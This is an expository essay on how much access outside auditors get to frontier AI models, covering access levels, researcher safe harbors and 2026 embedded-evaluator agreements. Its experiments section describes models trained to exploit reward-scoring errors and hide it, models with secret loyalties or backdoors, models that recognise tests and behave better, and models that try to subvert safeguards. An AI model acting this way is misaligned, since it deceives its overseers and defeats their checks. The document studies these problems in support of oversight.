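*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) is mainly about the security problem. Farrell worked at Pour Demain, the think tank whose brief had brought the 2024 paper's terms into the debate over the Code. Tlaie and Farrell take their four levels of model access from Casper and colleagues and match tests to them. For instance, black-box access is enough to check how a model handles unfamiliar data, but a gradient-based search for backdoors needs more. They say that black-box testing mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe.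 That description is unfair to tests that measure what a model can do, and they are more careful in their conclusion, where they say that not every external assessment has to be white-box.

They rank threats to remote evaluations by the attacker's resources and by how deliberate the act must be, from someone accidentally publishing an access key to a government stealing the weights. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but think legal and geopolitical obstacles make this infeasible for now without an international authority like the one for nuclear power. Among the technical alternatives, they reject computing on encrypted data as far from ready for modern language models. They favour secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that even the machine's operator can't look into, but are unsure whether enclaves can handle models with billions of parameters. By January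 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined's software had run with such enclaves in tests with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Brundage and colleagues also tie access to the conclusion an auditor wants to draw. At the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels", an auditor spends a few weeks with mostly black-box access and relies heavily on what the company says. The second level takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and interviews with staff. The third adds white-box access and takes years. The fourth is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the second. They recommend the lowest level for leading AI systems in general and the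 second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They do not consider the two highest levels feasible yet.

The 2024 paper's ranking of model access does not cover models that a company has trained in secret. An auditor who holds all the weights of one model learns nothing about these others. To rule them out, the auditor would need records of how the company used its computers, which is information about the organisation that deeper access to a known model can't provide.

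*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) is the most direct attempt to give the Code's wording a practical meaning. It treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate factors that cannot simply replace one another. Even an evaluator with the full training data may struggle to find a backdoor through queries alone, and an evaluator with only three days can make little use of extensive documentation. The factors can partly compensate for one another, though. For example, output probabilities let an evaluator reach a statistically reliable result with fewer queries.

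Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels and match each to a standard that the Code mentions in explaining what is "appropriate":

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 working days | Best practice | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 working days | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
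| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 working days | More innovative methods | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The matching is their own interpretation of the Code, and they expect to revise it as practice changes. They also warn that meeting one of these standards does not guarantee compliance. Casper argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient, yet he co-wrote a scheme in which it can be the minimum. The scheme does fit the earlier paper's view that access should grow with the need for scrutiny. Its weakness is that it defines the two lower levels largely by what companies have already granted. Companies that share little could then keep the standard low, a risk similar to the one behind the 2024 paper's warning that early norms tend to persist.

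The later papers also disagree about what the familiar labels cover:

| What the evaluator gets | Tlaie and Farrell | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| The reasoning a model writes before answering | Grey-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Grey-box | Outside-the-box | Grey-box |
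| A version without safety training | Not classified | Outside-the-box | Black-box |

Casper and colleagues counted fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues do so only if evaluators can also change the score that the training tries to improve. Brundage and colleagues list fine-tuning under outside-the-box access in one table and under access to the system in another. The first placement is hard to defend, because fine-tuning changes the model itself, while outside-the-box access was meant for background information. The two sides of a contract that promised "grey-box access" could therefore understand the term quite differently. This is a good reason to name each kind of access separately, as the final Code does with activations and gradients.

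### Access for independent researchers

Most of these proposals concern evaluators who have an agreement with the developer. Academics and other independent researchers often have access only to the public product, and the developer can revoke even that. The research interfaces that Bucknall and Trager proposed in 2023 would solve part of this problem. Charnock and colleagues draw on Bucknall and Trager's work to argue that outsiders can interpret a company's results better if they can control how the model samples its answers.

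In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked companies to make two voluntary commitments to protect researchers from punishment if they test systems in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing security flaws. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would not take legal action against these researchers, and under a technical safe harbor, they would not close their accounts. The technical safe harbor matters because testing whether a model will help with a crime requires sending the kind of request that gets ordinary users banned.

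In their view, the most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. Otherwise, a company could withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it. Neither commitment would let anyone see a model's internals, but both would make black-box research safer. That is valuable if outsiders notice things that internal teams miss, and Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Longpre and others to support this point.

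In 2026, Brundage and colleagues extended the idea to professional auditors and asked policymakers as well as developers to provide the protection. They would limit it to auditors who follow established best practices, so that victims of real negligence would still have someone to hold liable.

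## Experiments on auditor access and the access evaluators receive

The disputes over the 2024 paper were mostly about what deeper access ought to reveal. Researchers have since measured some of what auditors learn from it, but only in a few small or artificial tests.

### Tests of the paper's main claim

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the best available techniques to remove harmful knowledge from language models, then tried to recover it with eleven kinds of attack. Five worked only through the model's input, so a black-box auditor could have used them. The other six changed the model's activations or weights. The researchers could undo the removal within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which could hardly have taught the models the subject from scratch. This suggests that most of the knowledge was still there.

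The success of the attacks on a model's internals also predicted how well input attacks outside the sample would do, and tended to overestimate it. An auditor who can alter the model as well as prompt it therefore gets a cautious estimate of what better prompts might achieve, while a black-box auditor who finds nothing learns only that certain prompts failed. The pattern isn't guaranteed to hold, and the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones. The study is also not an independent check on the 2024 paper, since Casper worked on both.

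*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test Anthropic ran that looked more like a real audit. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

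Four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion about access. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the black-box team. The exercise also can't show which kind of access mattered, because the successful teams had both white-box access and the training data. One of their methods was searching the training data, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

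In a larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), black-box tools worked best. The researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, which the models did not admit to when asked. An AI agent then audited the models with different sets of tools. The most effective were black-box tools in which other models wrote a wide range of prompts, though tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped.

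Some tools in that test worked well alone but didn't help the agent, so a more skilled auditor might have learned more from the model's internals. Even so, the result counts against any claim that white-box methods are always better. Varied prompts seem good at exposing a general tendency, but the case for deeper access is stronger for abilities that training has suppressed, as in the experiment by Che and colleagues.

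None of these tests resolves the problem that a model may recognise it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators therefore need white-box access. An evaluator who sees only good answers can't tell whether the model is safe or has noticed the test, and the model's internals may help distinguish the two. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Apollo, METR and the US government's CAISI lack the time and access they need to test models rigorously.

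### From queries to visits

When Casper and colleagues published their paper, the known outside audits of leading models were black-box. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators still often had only black-box access. Some could now read a model's chain of thought and had more time to work, but access varied from one evaluation to the next. Companies shared little technical information, and evaluators had no way to verify much of it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

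In March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. Anthropic gave him substantial access to relevant internal systems and information, according to METR (2026), and staff were available to answer his questions. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating a security incident involving OpenAI's internal models.

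In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call the March visit the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. They also report that evaluators on the OpenAI visit couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that the evaluators had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

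In 2024, outside auditors could query a model but saw little of the company that developed it. The evaluators at OpenAI were inside the company and had some outside-the-box access, but they couldn't query the model. They therefore lacked black-box access, which Cen and Alur consider the minimum for any audit.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026), Amodei commits Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals do. He cites as a precedent the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. ARC had suggested the same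 precedent to NTIA in 2023, so the idea of embedded evaluators predates the 2024 paper.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description does not mention any level of access, so a company could keep such a pledge with a modest black-box test while breaking a promise of employee-like access.

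More than 100 people signed an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), to make the promises more specific. They included Casper and Robert Trager, co-author of the 2023 paper on structured access. The signatories ask for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, including the same systems, data and offices, and private conversations with staff. Evaluators should keep editorial control and be able to speak to the company's board. A company could redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also want several evaluator organisations inside each company, payment that doesn't depend on the findings, and protection from retaliation.

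### The terms evaluators received

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead show the evidence to evaluators, who would share what they could and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

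OpenAI set narrower limits. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scope of each agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run to date and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

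The other two assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published more of their terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions | Like that of highly privileged employees | Findings and evidence, under the evaluator's editorial control | Time-limited, for listed reasons only |
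| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records for six people over four months | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees say | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks | One report, covering released models only | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |

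Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against careless use of offhand remarks, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that evaluators can only hear on site. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

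Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected the results. Its agreement covers at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public won't see the findings on that model. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

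On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing but can't check the reasoning. The purposes the open letter allows include protecting trade secrets, but a right to redact anything non-public goes well beyond them.

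METR published a disagreement with Anthropic, despite redaction, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data for the review. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

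### How the new access compares with the paper's proposals

Having evaluators work on site is similar to using the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues proposed, and the rationale is the same. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that physical security lets a company show evaluators more sensitive systems than it could remotely. They concede that evaluators on site may come across secrets, and suggest supervision, vetting, and a waiting period before an evaluator can take certain other jobs. OpenAI's protocols include such waiting periods. Casper and colleagues envisaged a regulator enforcing rules on conflicts of interest, but in these agreements the companies and evaluators settle the rules between themselves.

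Outside-the-box access has grown the most. In 2024, few outside auditors could have expected access to source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems or documentation, or discussions with researchers. OpenAI now lists all of these among what assessors may receive, depending on the assessment.

Progress on white-box access is harder to see. OpenAI's published scopes clearly describe analysis of a model's internals only for Goodfire. Transluce will read raw chains of thought, which the later papers classify as black-box or grey-box access. METR will sample outputs from versions of the model saved during training, which is black-box testing at an earlier stage. Employee-like access at Anthropic may well include activations and gradients, but the company's announcement doesn't list them. An embedded evaluator can therefore see a great deal of a company and still lack some of the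 white-box tools that the 2024 paper argues auditors need.

Two of the conditions in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would narrow that gap. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do comparable risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, and a company that refused a request would have to explain why. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Amodei's pledge of ongoing access is closer to continuous assessment than pilots of six weeks or four months are.

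Casper co-wrote both the 2024 paper and those recommendations, which ties the paper to the debate more firmly than citations do. The open letter does not mention the paper. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, links to it to support the claim that testing only the final version of a model is insufficient. The paper's main argument is instead about how much of a system an auditor can see, and the five limits of black-box audits it describes would apply at any stage of development.

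The link fits Apollo's supporting reasons better. One is that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, which an auditor would need outside-the-box access to examine. Another is that models can recognise tests. Apollo employed three of the paper's authors in 2024, so the citation is weak evidence that the argument had reached new readers. By January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had cited the paper more precisely, for its types of access, its safeguards, and the claim that limited access makes evaluations less rigorous, but Casper co-authored both papers.

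### Objections to embedded evaluation

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states one objection in its title and discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. She adds that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a good test score may only mean the model has learned to game the test. On this view, it is too early to talk of verification. Irene Solaiman, a policy official at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

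Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing that each assessment be built around safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. The pilot at OpenAI follows this plan, and one of its four claims is that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. An evaluator with the right records could disprove that claim with a single clear case, but proving it is much harder because monitoring may have missed some attempts. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

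Gyges's more basic complaint is that METR isn't independent enough to check Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. The comparison with banks is weak on authority, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Law could supply some of the missing authority. Illinois's SB 315, for instance, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, though to check compliance with the law rather than to work from inside the company.

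Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's pilots and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are narrow, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

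OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The claim about standards is unconvincing, because two months earlier the open letter had set out minimum conditions and pointed to an existing standard, AEF-1, for the terms of outside evaluations. The claim that the relationships will deepen is plausible, because Transluce describes its pilot as a first step and says that it and OpenAI intend a more complete assessment, with broader and deeper access, in early 2027. But Transluce also says that its present access is "not comparable" to an employee's.
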